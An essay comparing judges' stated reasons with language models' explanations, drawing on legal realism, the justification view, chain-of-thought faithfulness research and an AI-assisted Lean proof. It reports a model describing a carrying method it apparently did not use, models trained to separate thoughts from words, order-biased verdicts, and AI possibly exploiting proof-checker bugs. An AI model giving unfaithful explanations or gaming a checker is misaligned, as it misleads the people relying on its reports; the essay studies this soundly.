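# Whether stated reasons reflect the real grounds of judicial and AI verdicts

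## Verdicts, stated reasons and operative grounds

Judges usually give reasons for their decisions. So do language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, when a user asks for them. In both cases, the stated reasons may not be what produced the decision. Lawyers have argued for about a century over whether the reasons judges give contribute to their decisions, and computer scientists have studied the same question about machines for roughly the last ten years.

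A dispute over a deposit shows the problem. When a tenant moves out of a flat in Leeds, the landlord keeps £400 of the tenant's deposit to replace a stained carpet. The tenant says the stain was there when he arrived, and he takes the claim to the county court. Under the Ministry of Justice's *Practice Direction 27A*, a judge usually needs an itemised account of the breaches from the landlord, with invoices and estimates. The judge finds for the landlord. She must give reasons under *Part 27 The Small Claims Track* (2014), the court rules for small cases, and her reason is that the tenant signed an inventory on moving in which described the carpet as clean. A language model is then given the same papers and asked for a decision with reasons, and it also finds for the landlord and cites the inventory.

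The example is plausible. Bastin (2025), of the Tenancy Deposit Scheme, says that its adjudicators handle tens of thousands of deposit disputes a year. In a speech published as *Innovations in the Housing Sector* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2025), Sir Geoffrey Vos, Master of the Rolls and head of civil justice in England and Wales, said he was sure that many property disputes "could be amenable to machine-made decision-making". He left open whether society would want a machine to decide who may stay in their home.

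But suppose the tenant arrived late and was curt with the judge, and she came to dislike him. Suppose also that the landlord's statement came first in the model's file, and that the model would have found for the tenant if the tenant's had come first. Neither fact appears in the stated reasons. What would have to be true for the inventory to be the real reason for each verdict?

### Two ways for reasons to fail

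A verdict is the outcome that a judge or a model reaches on a question, apart from any reasons for it. In this example, the verdict is that the landlord keeps the £400. A stated reason is a consideration that the opinion or explanation offers in support of the verdict, such as the signed inventory. An operative ground is a factor that helped to produce the verdict, whether or not anyone stated it. Ideally, the inventory is both a stated reason and an operative ground, and no other important factor contributed to the verdict.

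Reasons can fall short of this by leaving something out. If the judge relied on the inventory but was also influenced by the tenant's manner, his manner is an omitted ground, and her stated reason is true but incomplete. Reasons can also include something that did not affect the verdict. If she had made up her mind before anyone produced the inventory, and would have found for the landlord without it, the inventory is an inoperative reason. Her judgment is then a rationalisation, a justification built for a verdict already reached on other grounds. The tenant never has the chance to answer an omitted ground, while an inoperative reason leads him to attack the inventory on appeal, even though discrediting it would not have changed the judge's mind.

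Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, make nearly the same distinction for models. They call an explanation complete if it discloses the causally critical factors. They call a step causally relevant only if it affects the answer, so an assertion is not causally relevant if replacing it with its opposite leaves the answer unchanged. This is a version of the counterfactual test, in which one changes a single factor, holds the rest of the case fixed and checks whether the verdict changes. The test is known to miss grounds in cases of overdetermination, where two grounds were each sufficient for the verdict and removing either one alone does not change it.

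A statement of reasons can be complete without listing everything the verdict depended on, such as the judge's ability to read. The Federal Judicial Center's *Appellate Opinion Writing*, a guide for American federal judges, describes the purpose of an opinion as communicating the decision and its supporting reasons, not recording everything the judge learned on the way. Barez and colleagues likewise do not expect a model to put every internal computation into words. Leaving out a ground makes the statement incomplete when that ground mattered enough to the verdict, which is a matter of degree.

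Whether a reason is good is a separate question from whether it led to the verdict. A judge can act on a bad reason and report it accurately, or give an excellent reason that played no part in her decision.

### Lying, self-deception and honest error

If the judge's stated reasons do misdescribe her grounds, she may be lying, deceiving herself or honestly mistaken. She is lying if she knows that irritation decided the case but says the inventory did, even if her point about the inventory is sound. She is deceiving herself if she suspected that irritation decided it and deliberately avoided finding out. She is honestly mistaken if she sincerely asked herself what moved her and got the answer wrong.

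Posner (2013), writing in *Judicial Opinions and Appellate Advocacy in Federal Courts* after thirty years as a US federal appeals judge, thought his colleagues were not candid about how they decide. Many of them would say that nothing outside the law influences their votes, and he thought that some of these judges know better and that the sincere ones are fooling themselves. His account should probably also allow for honest error. Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, cites psychological findings that people may have no direct access to the processes that shaped their judgments, and that they can produce convincing reasons even for choices whose outcomes experimenters had secretly manipulated. A person who defends a choice she never made may be answering a question that introspection cannot settle, rather than protecting her self-image.

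People are sincere when they state the reasons they believe they acted on. Sincerity therefore rules out lying but leaves the other two possibilities open. Lying is harder to define for a model, because it is unclear what would count as the model believing one thing and writing another. One can still ask whether the model's explanation matches the process that produced its answer.

### How a judgment comes to be written

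In the deposit case, one judge hears the claim, decides it and gives the reasons. The hearing is informal and generally takes place in the judge's room. The Ministry of Justice direction lets her give reasons as briefly and simply as the case allows, normally aloud at the hearing. If she decides without a hearing, she prepares a note of her reasons and the court sends a copy to each party.

In higher courts, more people are involved between the verdict and the written reasons, and more time passes. In a US federal court of appeals, a panel of judges reads the written arguments, questions the lawyers at a hearing and then confers in private, speaking in order of seniority. The judges take a vote, and although it is tentative, Posner remarks that a judge may stick to it to save face. One of them then takes on the opinion, and Posner believes that in most chambers a law clerk writes the first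 draft. Clerks are typically recent law graduates who stay for a year. The judge may edit the draft perfunctorily or come close to rewriting it.

On Posner's account, clerks tend to think their job is to write a brief for the outcome their judge has voted for, and a clerk who discovers a problem at this stage may be tempted to hide it. A reason in the published opinion may be one that first occurred to the clerk some weeks after the vote. Even if it is a good reason, it was not an operative ground of that vote unless the judge had also thought of it before voting, although it may help to stop the vote from changing.

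Alex Kozinski, a judge on another federal appeals court, was more optimistic. He argued that judges have to give their clerks reasons, and that any decent clerk will challenge weak ones. Posner doubted that clerks argue much with people who can fire them. His own account is based on impressions rather than a count, and he wrote his own opinions and disapproved of colleagues who did not. He also conceded that most federal appeals can be resolved by straightforwardly applying settled law, and that judges mostly do decide them that way. The problem arises in the substantial minority of argued cases where a mainstream judge could write a respectable opinion for either side.

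Some judges are starting to get help from software as well as clerks. In *Jueces de California están probando un nuevo asistente judicial con inteligencia artificial*, Mihalovich and Johnson (2026) reported that judges in California were testing an AI assistant and that litigants would not know whether it was reviewing their case.

Some decisions come without reasons. Juries in England and the United States normally announce only a verdict. English judges have less freedom to omit reasons. According to the case law in 33 Bedford Row's *Court / Tribunal duty to give adequate reasons for decision*, a lack of reasons can itself be a ground of appeal, because without them the losing party cannot tell whether the judge made an error. The US Supreme Court often gives no reasons on its emergency docket, where parties ask it to intervene quickly while a case is still in the lower courts. The news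 organisation ProPublica counted 63 substantive emergency orders in the term that ended in October 2025, against 56 signed decisions in argued cases. In its analysis, which goes back two decades, only 17% of the emergency votes left any public record.

Written explanations have recently become more common. In *What the emergency docket actually looks like*, Davis found written opinions for 27.9% of the substantive applications in most of that same term, up from none in 2015–17. NewsNation's *Trump notches winning streak in Supreme Court emergency docket deluge* reports that Justices Brett Kavanaugh and Amy Coney Barrett have defended issuing rulings without explanation, arguing that explaining preliminary thinking may "create a lock-in effect" as a case goes on. If they are right, written reasons can influence later verdicts as well as explain earlier ones.

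### How a model comes to answer

A language model produces text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. It uses all the text so far, including the tenancy papers and the user's question, to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The model produces the word "landlord" in the verdict the same way as every other word. This procedure doesn't require the model to give reasons, so it can answer with a one-word decision if the user asks for that.

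Reasons can come before or after an answer. A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a model writes before its final answer. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a model has to find the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 centimetres. It writes out its working, using Pythagoras' theorem to get 13 for the third side, then adds the three lengths and answers 30. Each line becomes part of the input for the next, so the written 13 can affect the final answer. A model writes an after-the-fact explanation once it has answered, so the explanation cannot have helped to produce the answer, though it may still describe correctly what did.

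A model may write its reasons first and still not base its verdict on them. The computation that produces each token does not appear in the text, and it may already favour a verdict for the landlord before the model writes anything about inventories. Researchers can sometimes examine this computation directly. Barez and colleagues describe work by Lindsey and others on how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model that Anthropic released in 2024, added 36 and 59. The model relied partly on something like a lookup table, with an entry for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When asked how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding digit by digit and carrying the one. The lookup table is an omitted ground, and the carrying may well be an inoperative reason.

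Barez and colleagues think such a mismatch is partly built in, because a model follows many computational routes at once, while a chain of thought is a single line of sentences and can trace at most one of them. Most of the evidence for this comes from smaller models. Other researchers reply that on hard problems a model needs the written steps to reach the answer, so the text is part of the computation. The deposit dispute is probably easy enough for a current model to decide without writing anything down first, so the written reasoning could have no effect on the verdict.

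### Faithfulness and plausibility

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish between an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, and its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the output. Carrying the one is a plausible account of how the model added 36 and 59, but an unfaithful one. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that the worst case may be a plausible but unfaithful explanation given to someone who takes it at face value. Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes that the accompanying explanation describes how the model reached it.

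Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by reading it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Explanations can also help people without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would come to trust the explanations that highlighted words and would make better decisions, even though none of the explanations would be true. They also advise against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation always loses something because it simplifies the process it describes, so they suggest asking whether it is faithful enough for a given task. They were writing before chains of thought were common, mostly about methods that mark which input words mattered, but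 their definitions apply to chains of thought too.

They also apply to judges. People rationalise too, so it may seem unfair to hold models to a stricter standard. Barez and colleagues give three reasons for doing so: humans in critical fields can be cross-examined against documents; developers can train a model, even by accident, to separate its thoughts from its words, which people do not normally train to do; and researchers may examine the inside of a model in ways that nobody may examine a person. Only the third reason clearly holds when the person is a judge. The tenant cannot cross-examine the judge about her grounds, and a former advocate has had years of practice in arguing for conclusions that somebody else chose.

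### Four views of the gap

Legal realists hold that judges often reach the verdict first, on something like a hunch, and then write the opinion to justify it. They like to quote the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes's line that "general propositions do not decide concrete cases". On the justification view, this does no harm, because a verdict should be judged by whether the stated reasons support it, however the judge reached it. Defenders of candour object that judges owe litigants the reasons they believe they acted on, not merely the best ones available. A fourth view is that a duty to give reasons makes a sound verdict more likely because it "concentrates the mind", in the words of the case law that 33 Bedford Row collects.

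## The legal realist view: opinions justify decisions already reached

Legal realism was a loose movement of American lawyers, judges and law professors in the 1920s and 1930s. Its members disagreed about a great deal, but most doubted that judges reach verdicts the way a typical opinion suggests, by starting with a rule and applying it to the facts.

Holmes had anticipated the realists in an 1897 lecture, *The Path of the Law*. He said that judges mostly write in the language of logic, and that people find this comforting because they long for certainty. But "you can give any conclusion a logical form", and he thought that behind the form lay a judgment about the worth of competing policies, often one the judge had made without noticing. His line about general propositions comes from *Lochner v. New York* (1905), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law limiting bakers to sixty hours'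 work a week. The majority reasoned from the freedom to make contracts. Holmes, dissenting, thought they were really relying on an economic theory, and that a principle as general as liberty could not settle whether this law was valid.

### The judge's hunch

Hutcheson (1929), a federal trial judge in Texas, described the process from his own experience in *The Judgment Intuitive*. As a young lawyer, he had heard a judge say that he would brood over a hard case and wait for his hunch, and thought it was a poor joke. After eleven years as a judge, Hutcheson admitted that he did the same.

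Hutcheson decided plain cases "more or less offhand" and by rule of thumb. In difficult ones, he considered all the evidence and argument, then waited for the hunch, an intuitive flash that connected the question with the decision. To write the opinion, he then reviewed the legal categories that might apply and selected those that would support the result he wanted, because a judge "must at least appear reasonable". In one patent case, one side called the device a brilliant invention and the other a routine mechanical improvement. Hutcheson told the lawyers that he would wait to see whether an "answering flash" came. It did, so he found for the patent holder and wrote an opinion so full of legal language that even the lawyer who had no patience with hunches accepted it.

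Hutcheson thought judges ought to decide hard cases by hunch, and his own hunches came from the evidence rather than from personal feelings such as dislike of a tenant who turned up late. When two ships had collided and each crew testified for its own side, he replayed the accident in his head, placing each witness where that witness said he had been, until he found an arrangement that worked. But he also reported that once a judge has decided, the route he took may be "wholly lost to view", which would make honest mistakes about his grounds hard to avoid.

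### Working backward

Frank (1930), in *Law and the Modern Mind*, turned Hutcheson's description into a general theory. Jerome Frank, then a practising lawyer and later a federal appeals judge, argued that people seldom reason from premises to a conclusion in ordinary life. They begin with a vague conclusion and look for premises to support it, and he saw no reason to think that judges reason differently. He quoted a private letter from James Kent, a celebrated New York judge of the early nineteenth century, who said that he first mastered the facts and saw where justice lay, and only then searched the authorities. Kent said a technical rule might occasionally get in his way, but he almost always found principles to suit his view.

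Frank's best evidence is a comparison of Georgia and Iowa courts by a law professor named Tulin. Courts in both states considered whether a drunk driver who sped recklessly, ran a man over and badly injured him was guilty of assault with intent to kill. Georgia courts held that reckless disregard for life was as good as intent, while Iowa courts required an actual purpose to kill. Their opinions read like a disagreement about what intent means, but the penalty for reckless driving was much lighter in Georgia, and the different definitions allowed the courts to impose roughly the same punishment. Frank concluded that they had started from the punishment. If he was right, the opinions omitted a real ground for the decisions, which a reader could hardly have found in any single opinion from either state.

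Put as an argument, the realist case runs like this:

1. Legal materials often support more than one result.
2. Judges usually reach a result before they have a full argument for it.
3. They write the opinion to persuade readers that the result is right.
4. So the opinion is poor evidence of why the case came out as it did.

### Two results from the same law

In 1950 Karl Llewellyn, a law professor and leading realist, published a list of 28 pairs of opposing canons, the maxims that judges cite when interpreting statutes. He called one canon in each pair the thrust and the other the parry. One thrust is that "if language is plain and unambiguous it must be given effect". Its parry is that judges need not follow the literal words where this would produce absurd or mischievous consequences or defeat the statute's obvious purpose.

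In an older case, *Church of the Holy Trinity v. United States* (1892), a New York church had hired a clergyman from England, although a federal statute forbade anyone to bring in a foreigner under contract to perform "labor or service of any kind". The statute exempted actors, lecturers and singers, among others, but not clergy. The lower court applied the words as written and ruled against the church. The Supreme Court conceded that the words covered the contract but ruled for the church, reasoning that Congress had meant to keep out cheap manual labour. Both courts relied on respectable canons, the lower court on following a statute's plain words and the Supreme Court on following its purpose. The canons don't explain why the Supreme Court chose one over the other, so something else must, perhaps a feeling that it would be silly to fine a church for hiring a minister.

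However, opposed canons are not always equally strong. Most literal readings are not absurd, and a judge who called one absurd merely because she disliked the result would convince nobody. Etchemendy, in *Legal Realism and Legal Reality*, also thinks that the realists drew too strong a conclusion from this kind of example. If lawyers can construct equally good arguments for opposite results, then ordinary lawyers often cannot work out the right answer, but there may still be one. The realists can concede this, at least where opinions are concerned. They need only say that a competent judge could have written a respectable opinion for either side, because a reader then can't tell from the opinion why she chose the side she did.

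### Hunches that fail

The realists' evidence that judges reach a result before they find reasons for it is mostly testimony from a few candid judges. Hutcheson was describing hard cases, and Frank extended the account to most cases based on general psychology, decades before anyone ran controlled experiments on judges.

Even if judges lean towards a result before they find reasons for it, a leaning is not yet a verdict. Frank wrote that a person who cannot find acceptable arguments for a conclusion will reject it and look for another, unless he is "arbitrary or mad". Suppose the judge in the deposit case leans towards the landlord because the tenant annoyed her, then looks for a justification and finds the signed inventory. If she would have changed her mind without it, the inventory is an operative ground, even though she thought of it second and her annoyance is also an operative ground.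 The order in which she thought of her reasons is therefore not enough to show that she was rationalising.

When a judge abandons a result because she cannot justify it, American lawyers say that the opinion "won't write". Tumonis (2012), in *Legal Realism & Judicial Decision-Making*, follows the legal scholar Frederick Schauer in calling this rare, since the law is complex and contradictory enough to supply a justification for most results. That may be so, but it is hard to check because nobody outside the judge's chambers sees the drafts she abandons.

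There is less doubt that judges write to persuade. Hutcheson said that he did, and Posner said that law clerks do. A former president of the American Bar Association advised the young Frank to make the judge want to decide in his favour, and only then to cite precedents that would justify it. Persuasive reasons can still be accurate, because a judge may set down what persuaded her. But in a hard case she could have written much the same opinion if she had decided for other reasons, so the opinion is weak evidence of her grounds. An opinion reveals more when she could have justified only one result. The reader still does not know what she felt about the parties, but he knows that the law would have made it hard for her to decide the other way.

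### Do rules do any work?

Tumonis calls it a myth that the realists held a much stronger thesis, that rules have no influence on verdicts and appear in the opinion only for show. Frank came close to that thesis when he wrote that "the rules are incidental, the decisions are the thing". But he acknowledged in a footnote to the same book that rules help a judge check her hunches and may also suggest them.

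Underhill Moore, a law professor who thought that rules had little control over decisions, tried to find out what decided cases instead. Courts in New York and Pennsylvania had settled a point of banking law one way, and a court in South Carolina had settled it the other way. Moore and a colleague studied how banks in those states dealt with customers' overdue notes, and concluded that the bankers' habits had probably influenced the decisions. Fuller (1934), in *American Legal Realism*, pointed out that the South Carolina court had split two to two. Moore's explanation could account for two of the judges' votes, but the other two judges had voted the opposite way despite living among the same bankers. Fuller also wondered how the judges could have known about habits that had taken Moore's investigators months to discover.

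The philosopher Brian Leiter has given the more defensible reading of the realists. He argues that they shared the view that judges respond mainly to the facts of the case, including facts that the official rules treat as irrelevant, and less to the rules themselves. His favourite illustration is Herman Oliphant's 1928 study of old decisions on promises not to compete. Judges had enforced some of these promises and refused to enforce others, and the rules they recited did not explain the difference. Oliphant found that they enforced the promises of people who had sold a business, but not those of employees who had left a job. A reader could have predicted the verdicts better from this pattern than from the opinions.

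On this view, judges are fairly predictable, because people with similar training react alike to similar situations. Frank put more weight on the individual judge's personality. He cited a survey of New York City magistrates from 1914 to 1916, in which one magistrate discharged a single person out of 546 charged with intoxication, while another found 531 out of 673 not guilty. The two magistrates saw different defendants, but it is hard to believe the two groups differed that much.

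The moderate thesis allows that rules narrow the judge's options, but holds that her reaction to the facts decides among them. In the deposit case, she may see a landlord who kept careful records and a tenant who signed things without reading them, and feel that the tenant should bear the loss. The inventory would then matter to her more as a sign of who had behaved responsibly than as evidence about the carpet.

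### Fuller and Hart

Fuller accepted much of the realists' description. He agreed that judges often decide on considerations that do not count as legal and then torture the doctrine until it yields an acceptable basis, much as medieval judges used the rack to obtain the confession the law required. But he added that the doctrine sometimes makes this difficult, and that the judge's duty to publish a written account of the process "puts something of a damper" on it. He proposed letting judges state their non-technical considerations openly, which he expected to make their decisions easier to predict.

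Fuller thought the realists misunderstood how rules apply to new cases. Llewellyn had claimed that a judge who applies a rule to something its author never thought of always extends the rule, even when every lawyer would apply it the same way. Fuller imagined a statute against carrying a concealed dangerous weapon, and then the invention of a death ray the size of a fountain pen. The statute obviously covers the death ray. No legislator had pictured such a device, but legislators can intend a whole class of things without picturing each member. If Fuller is right, a judge can apply a rule to a new situation without making new law.

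Fuller also told a classroom story in which two men are hunting in the same swamp, each unaware of the other, and one shoots a duck that lands in the other's arms. Arguing from the legal doctrine of possession, his students split fairly evenly over who owned it. When he asked what they would say if they knew no law, they all gave it to the man who had shot it. Fuller used the story to show that a bad theory can destroy certainty. But it also poses a difficulty for the view that rules don't affect decisions, since legal concepts had apparently changed the verdict of about half the class. A realist could answer that the students had nothing at stake, and that a judge who felt sure about the duck would have found a doctrine to support that verdict.

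The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied to the rule-sceptics in *The Concept of Law* (1961). He granted that rules are uncertain in borderline cases. A rule against vehicles in the park plainly excludes cars, but a judge might have to choose whether it excludes roller skates. He thought the sceptics wrongly extended this uncertainty to rules as a whole. Hart compared judges to chess players, who may see a move at once and still be guided by the rules. Judges either try consciously to follow rules, he argued, or decide by intuition and justify the result by rules they were already disposed to observe. People show that they accept a rule partly by appealing to it when challenged and by criticising themselves and others for breaking it.

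This is a good reply to the claim that rules have no effect, and it explains how a hunch can be legally sound. It is less helpful for working out what led to a particular verdict, because a judge who has absorbed the rule and a judge who dislikes the tenant may both immediately favour the landlord, and both will cite the rule if challenged.

### Easy cases and disputed facts

In 1930 Frank cited the volume of litigation as evidence that the law is uncertain. Courts were deciding hundreds of cases every week on points of law alone, and he reasoned that the losing lawyers would not have gone to court if the law were predictable. This argument is weak because people mostly go to court when the outcome is in doubt. A landlord who clearly owes his tenant the deposit will usually pay it back, and no judge writes an opinion about it. Appeals filter the cases further, because few litigants will pay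 to contest a settled point. The law reports therefore contain far more than their share of hard cases. Leiter accepts this and limits the realists' claim to roughly the cases that reach appeal, and Posner thought judges could decide most of those by settled law too.

Frank had moved some way in this direction by the time he wrote a new preface for the 1949 printing, after seven years on an appeals court. He wrote that able lawyers correctly guess in most cases how appeal courts will rule, and that abandoning precedent would be "unthinkable". He maintained that his critics had misread him and that he had been writing mainly about trials. This defence has some merit, since much of the book does concern trials, but it is hard to reconcile with his remark that rules are incidental.

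Frank remained sceptical about facts, however. In most contested trials witnesses contradict each other, and the judge must decide whom to believe. A deep voice or a nervous tic may sway her without her knowing it. Frank imagined two judges, Alpha and Beta, each hearing the same dispute over a promissory note, a written promise to pay. Alpha decides for the person holding the note and Beta might decide for the person who signed it, yet their opinions would state identical rules. An appeal court would probably not catch the error, because it has only a printed record of the testimony and usually accepts the facts as the trial judge found them. William Hammond, a legal scholar whom Tumonis quotes, had similarly complained in 1881 that the real grounds of a decision "lie concealed under the statement of facts". The judge in Leeds could state the law of deposits perfectly and apply it correctly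 even if her dislike of the tenant had led her to disbelieve him about the stain.

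## The justification view: the origin of a verdict does not matter

The realists were describing how judges reach verdicts. On the justification view, an opinion is a public argument for a result, not a report of how the judge reached it, and readers should judge it as an argument. The tenant in Leeds is entitled to ask whether the signed inventory and the law on deposits support the landlord's claim to the £400. If they do, the judge's dislike of the tenant is no objection to the verdict.

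### Discovery and justification

Legal philosophers took this idea from the philosophy of science. In *Experience and Prediction*, Reichenbach (1938) pointed out that people's thinking is vague and skips steps, so no theory of knowledge could be logically complete and also describe it accurately. He proposed replacing the real steps with logical ones, which he called a rational reconstruction. A mathematician does something similar when he publishes a tidy proof that looks nothing like the way he found the theorem. Reichenbach called the way a thinker finds a result the context of discovery and the way he presents it the context of justification, and he left discovery to psychologists. He still wanted the reconstruction to correspond to the thinking it replaced, and he expected people to recognise in it what they had really meant.

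In *The Judicial Decision*, the American philosopher Richard Wasserstrom (1961) applied the distinction to judges without that requirement. He tried to settle the quarrel between the realists and the formalists, who held that judges reason by deduction from rules. He thought the realists were describing discovery and the formalists justification, so both could be right. Anderson (1992), in *"Discovery" in Judicial Decision-Making*, recounts Wasserstrom's main illustration. A scientist writes a thousand chemical formulas on slips of paper, draws one from a hat and announces that it is a vaccine against cancer. The method is ridiculous, but it has no bearing on whether the vaccine works, which other scientists can test. Wasserstrom likened a judge's hunch to the slip of paper and her opinion to a report of the test.

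In *Legal Reasoning and Legal Theory* (1978), the Scottish legal philosopher Neil MacCormick proposed a test for whether a verdict is justified. He separated what prompts a judge to favour one side from whether there are "good justifying reasons" for doing so. In a simple case, a judge justifies her verdict by deducing it from a valid rule and the proven facts. When two rival rules would each allow such a deduction, she must also justify her choice of rule. MacCormick wanted her to ask whether each rule is consistent with the rest of the law and fits its underlying principles, and then whether its consequences would be acceptable if courts applied it generally. He compared this to scientists testing rival hypotheses and rejecting the ones that fail.

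MacCormick also worried about judges' power. In a democracy, judges are supposed to apply the law that legislators make, but a judge who followed her hunches could in effect make her own. Anderson suspects that this worry shaped the theory, and that MacCormick and Wasserstrom made discovery look more irrational than it is so that they could use justification to control it.

The argument itself is short:

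1. A verdict is justified if good legal reasons support it.
2. Whether they support it depends on the law and the facts, and not on what the judge was thinking.
3. Therefore a verdict can be justified however the judge came to it.

One objection is that people can be right by luck. Silveira (2014), in *Discovery and Justification of Judicial Decisions*, gives the example of someone who never looks outside and tosses a coin to decide whether it is raining. His belief may be true, but he is not justified in holding it. A defender can answer that this person never checked his belief. If a vaccine were picked out of a hat, nobody would have grounds to trust it at first, but everybody would once it had passed its trials. Similarly, a judge who publishes her reasons lets others check them. If the reasons are sound, readers have grounds to accept the verdict even if she had none when she first leaned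 towards it.

### A proof that nobody had read

Mathematics best illustrates this view. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof came with a four-page note but no paper (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*). It was 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step.

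The people who maintain Lean and Mathlib, its main mathematical library, certified the proof the next day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four criteria: experts had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, the code compiled, two independent tools confirmed that the code proved that exact statement, and several checking programs accepted the proof. None of these concerns how Alpöge and Claude found the proof or requires anyone to understand it first. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports his own successful checks and begins an account that people can read. Two days after the release, his draft was 265 pages long and still depended on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove outright. So mathematicians knew the theorem was true before they could follow why.

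Even here, readers must be careful about what the check establishes. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for mathematicians, recommends several tests before anyone relies on Lean code written by AI. The blogger estimates, in a passage quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), that around 38 of 290 OpenAI theorems were released with Lean code that did not even state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never said that it did. One paper announced a proof of a conjecture open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code was only a corollary from the same paper. Legal reasons can fall short in the same way. The inventory may prove that the tenant signed a form describing the carpet as clean without proving that the carpet was clean.

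The checking program has to be reliable too. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, reports that AI models became good at finding bugs in such programs during 2026, and that some people began to wonder whether an AI might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem. He had just built a checker that comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof. Only human readers check a judicial opinion, and they may disagree about whether a step follows.

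But the more important difference between mathematical proofs and legal arguments would remain even if every reader were perfect. Unless mathematics is inconsistent, nobody can correctly prove both the Riemann hypothesis and its negation. Alpöge may have badly wanted the hypothesis to be true, but that desire could not have produced a valid proof of a falsehood. A judge who wants one side to win, however, may find a good argument for it even though there was also a good argument for the other side.

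### Two opinions about a duck

Fuller's story about a duck that one hunter shot and another caught describes this kind of dispute. Everyone agrees on the facts, and the judge only has to decide who owns the duck.

The judge could write an opinion in favor of the man who shot the duck. In *Pierson v. Post* (1805), a New York court ruled that chasing a fox was not enough to own it, but remarked that mortally wounding an animal could be enough if the hunter kept up the pursuit. The shooter had brought the duck down and would have gone to collect it. A rule that gave game to whoever was standing underneath would also do little to reward skill.

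The judge could also write an opinion for the man who caught the duck. The court in *Pierson* awarded the fox to a second man, who had killed it and carried it off, partly because a clear rule prevents quarrels. Who first held an animal is easy to establish, but hunters may argue at length about whose shot was fatal. Here, the catcher was holding the duck before the shooter could reach it.

The first opinion is perhaps a little better, but both are respectable. Each deduces its result from a rule, fits the precedent and has tolerable consequences, so each would probably pass MacCormick's tests. MacCormick came to accept that this happens often. In his 2005 book, *Rhetoric and the Rule of Law*, he wrote that judges can usually rule out some answers as clearly wrong but that more than one reasonable answer tends to remain. In *Deduction, Legal Reasoning, and the Rule of Law*, Spaak argues that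 the range is wider than MacCormick allowed, because interpreting the law depends on moral values and moral judgments are true only relative to a moral framework. The problem arises even if only two reasonable answers remain, so it does not depend on Spaak's view.

Suppose the judge rules for the shooter because she finds the catcher insufferable. A reader who checks her opinion line by line will find nothing wrong with it. If she had disliked the shooter instead, she would have written the other opinion, and the reader would have found nothing wrong with that one either. Her dislike decided the case, but her opinion omits it, and checking her stated reasons could not have exposed it.

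A defender of the justification view may say that the catcher has no complaint, since an impartial judge might also have decided against him. This is more convincing for a single case than for a judge's whole career. Suppose the judge hears twenty evenly balanced disputes, each on a different point of law, and always finds for the party she likes better. She can write a sound opinion in every case. But if she had tossed a coin each time, her opinions would have been just as good and she would have treated the parties more fairly.

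The justification view has trouble explaining what is wrong here. Silveira describes the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's view that a person need only do what a norm requires, even if she does it by chance. But when the law permits either verdict, a judge complies whichever she chooses, so Raz's standard gives no ground for criticising her choice. Ronald Dworkin, another legal philosopher, thought that when people deeply disagree about a decision, they should ask whether the decision-maker reached it responsibly. The judge with the coinless method would fail that test, but applying it requires looking at how she decided, which the justification view was meant to make unnecessary. Silveira adds that Dworkin offered little guidance on how to apply the test.

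### What limits the judge's choice

Defenders can reply that a judge must consider other cases when she writes an opinion. MacCormick held that she must decide today's case on grounds she is willing to apply to similar cases in future, and that she must also respect her own past rulings. In his example, King Solomon gave a disputed child to one of two women because she was its mother. If that was Solomon's reason, it had to be a reason for giving any child to its mother. A judge's reasons must generalise in this way even if her motives do not. So if she awards the duck to the shooter today, she must do the same for a shooter she dislikes in a similar case tomorrow.

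This stops her from favouring her friends on the same point of law indefinitely, but it does less to restrain her first choice. Spaak points out that consistency is necessary for a justified ruling but not sufficient, and both of the rules about ducks can be applied consistently. Any two cases also differ in some respect, so a judge who regrets her rule can look for a distinction, perhaps that the second duck was only grazed. Consistency also hardly limits how she decides disputed facts, since she can require every landlord to prove the damage and still believe only the tenants she likes.

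Appeals help more in the duck case. Ownership is a question of law here, so an appeal court could reach its own view instead of only asking whether the trial judge's was reasonable. The appeal judges may have their own leanings about hunting, but they have probably never met either hunter and are unlikely to share her feelings about this man. But the loser has to appeal, and few people would do so over a duck or a £400 deposit. Appeal courts also usually accept the trial judge's findings of fact, as Frank complained.

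The remaining reply is that a judge will give up a result she cannot justify, as Frank also thought. Wasserstrom held that judges should not announce a decision until they had tested it. Zenon Bankowski, a legal philosopher whom Anderson discusses, went further, arguing that testing is part of discovery. Nobody would say that a scientist had discovered a cure for cancer before showing that it worked, and Bankowski thought the same was true of a judge's untested leaning. If judges do test their leanings this way, the opinion can affect the verdict, and some biased leanings will never become verdicts. But the judge's leaning against the man who caught the duck passed the test, because there was a respectable argument for it.

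The safeguards these replies describe protect litigants best when the question is one of law, similar cases recur and someone can afford to appeal. The tenant in Leeds has little of this protection because his case depends on whether the judge believes him about one stain.

### Verdicts from a model

When Claude helps to prove a theorem in Lean, how it found the proof does not matter, for the reason already given. A model that decides the deposit dispute, however, is in the judge's position. It could probably write a respectable decision for either party, and if it favoured the landlord because his statement came first in the file, a reader could not tell that from the text.

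The appeal to consistency is the defenders' reply that changes most when the decider is a model. A judge remembers her rulings and may feel bound by them. A model normally starts each case with no record of its earlier verdicts unless someone supplies one, so it has no commitment to keep. A judge who reheard the tenant's case would remember the first hearing, but a model's operator can give it the same dispute again with the statements in the opposite order, or a thousand similar disputes, and compare the results.

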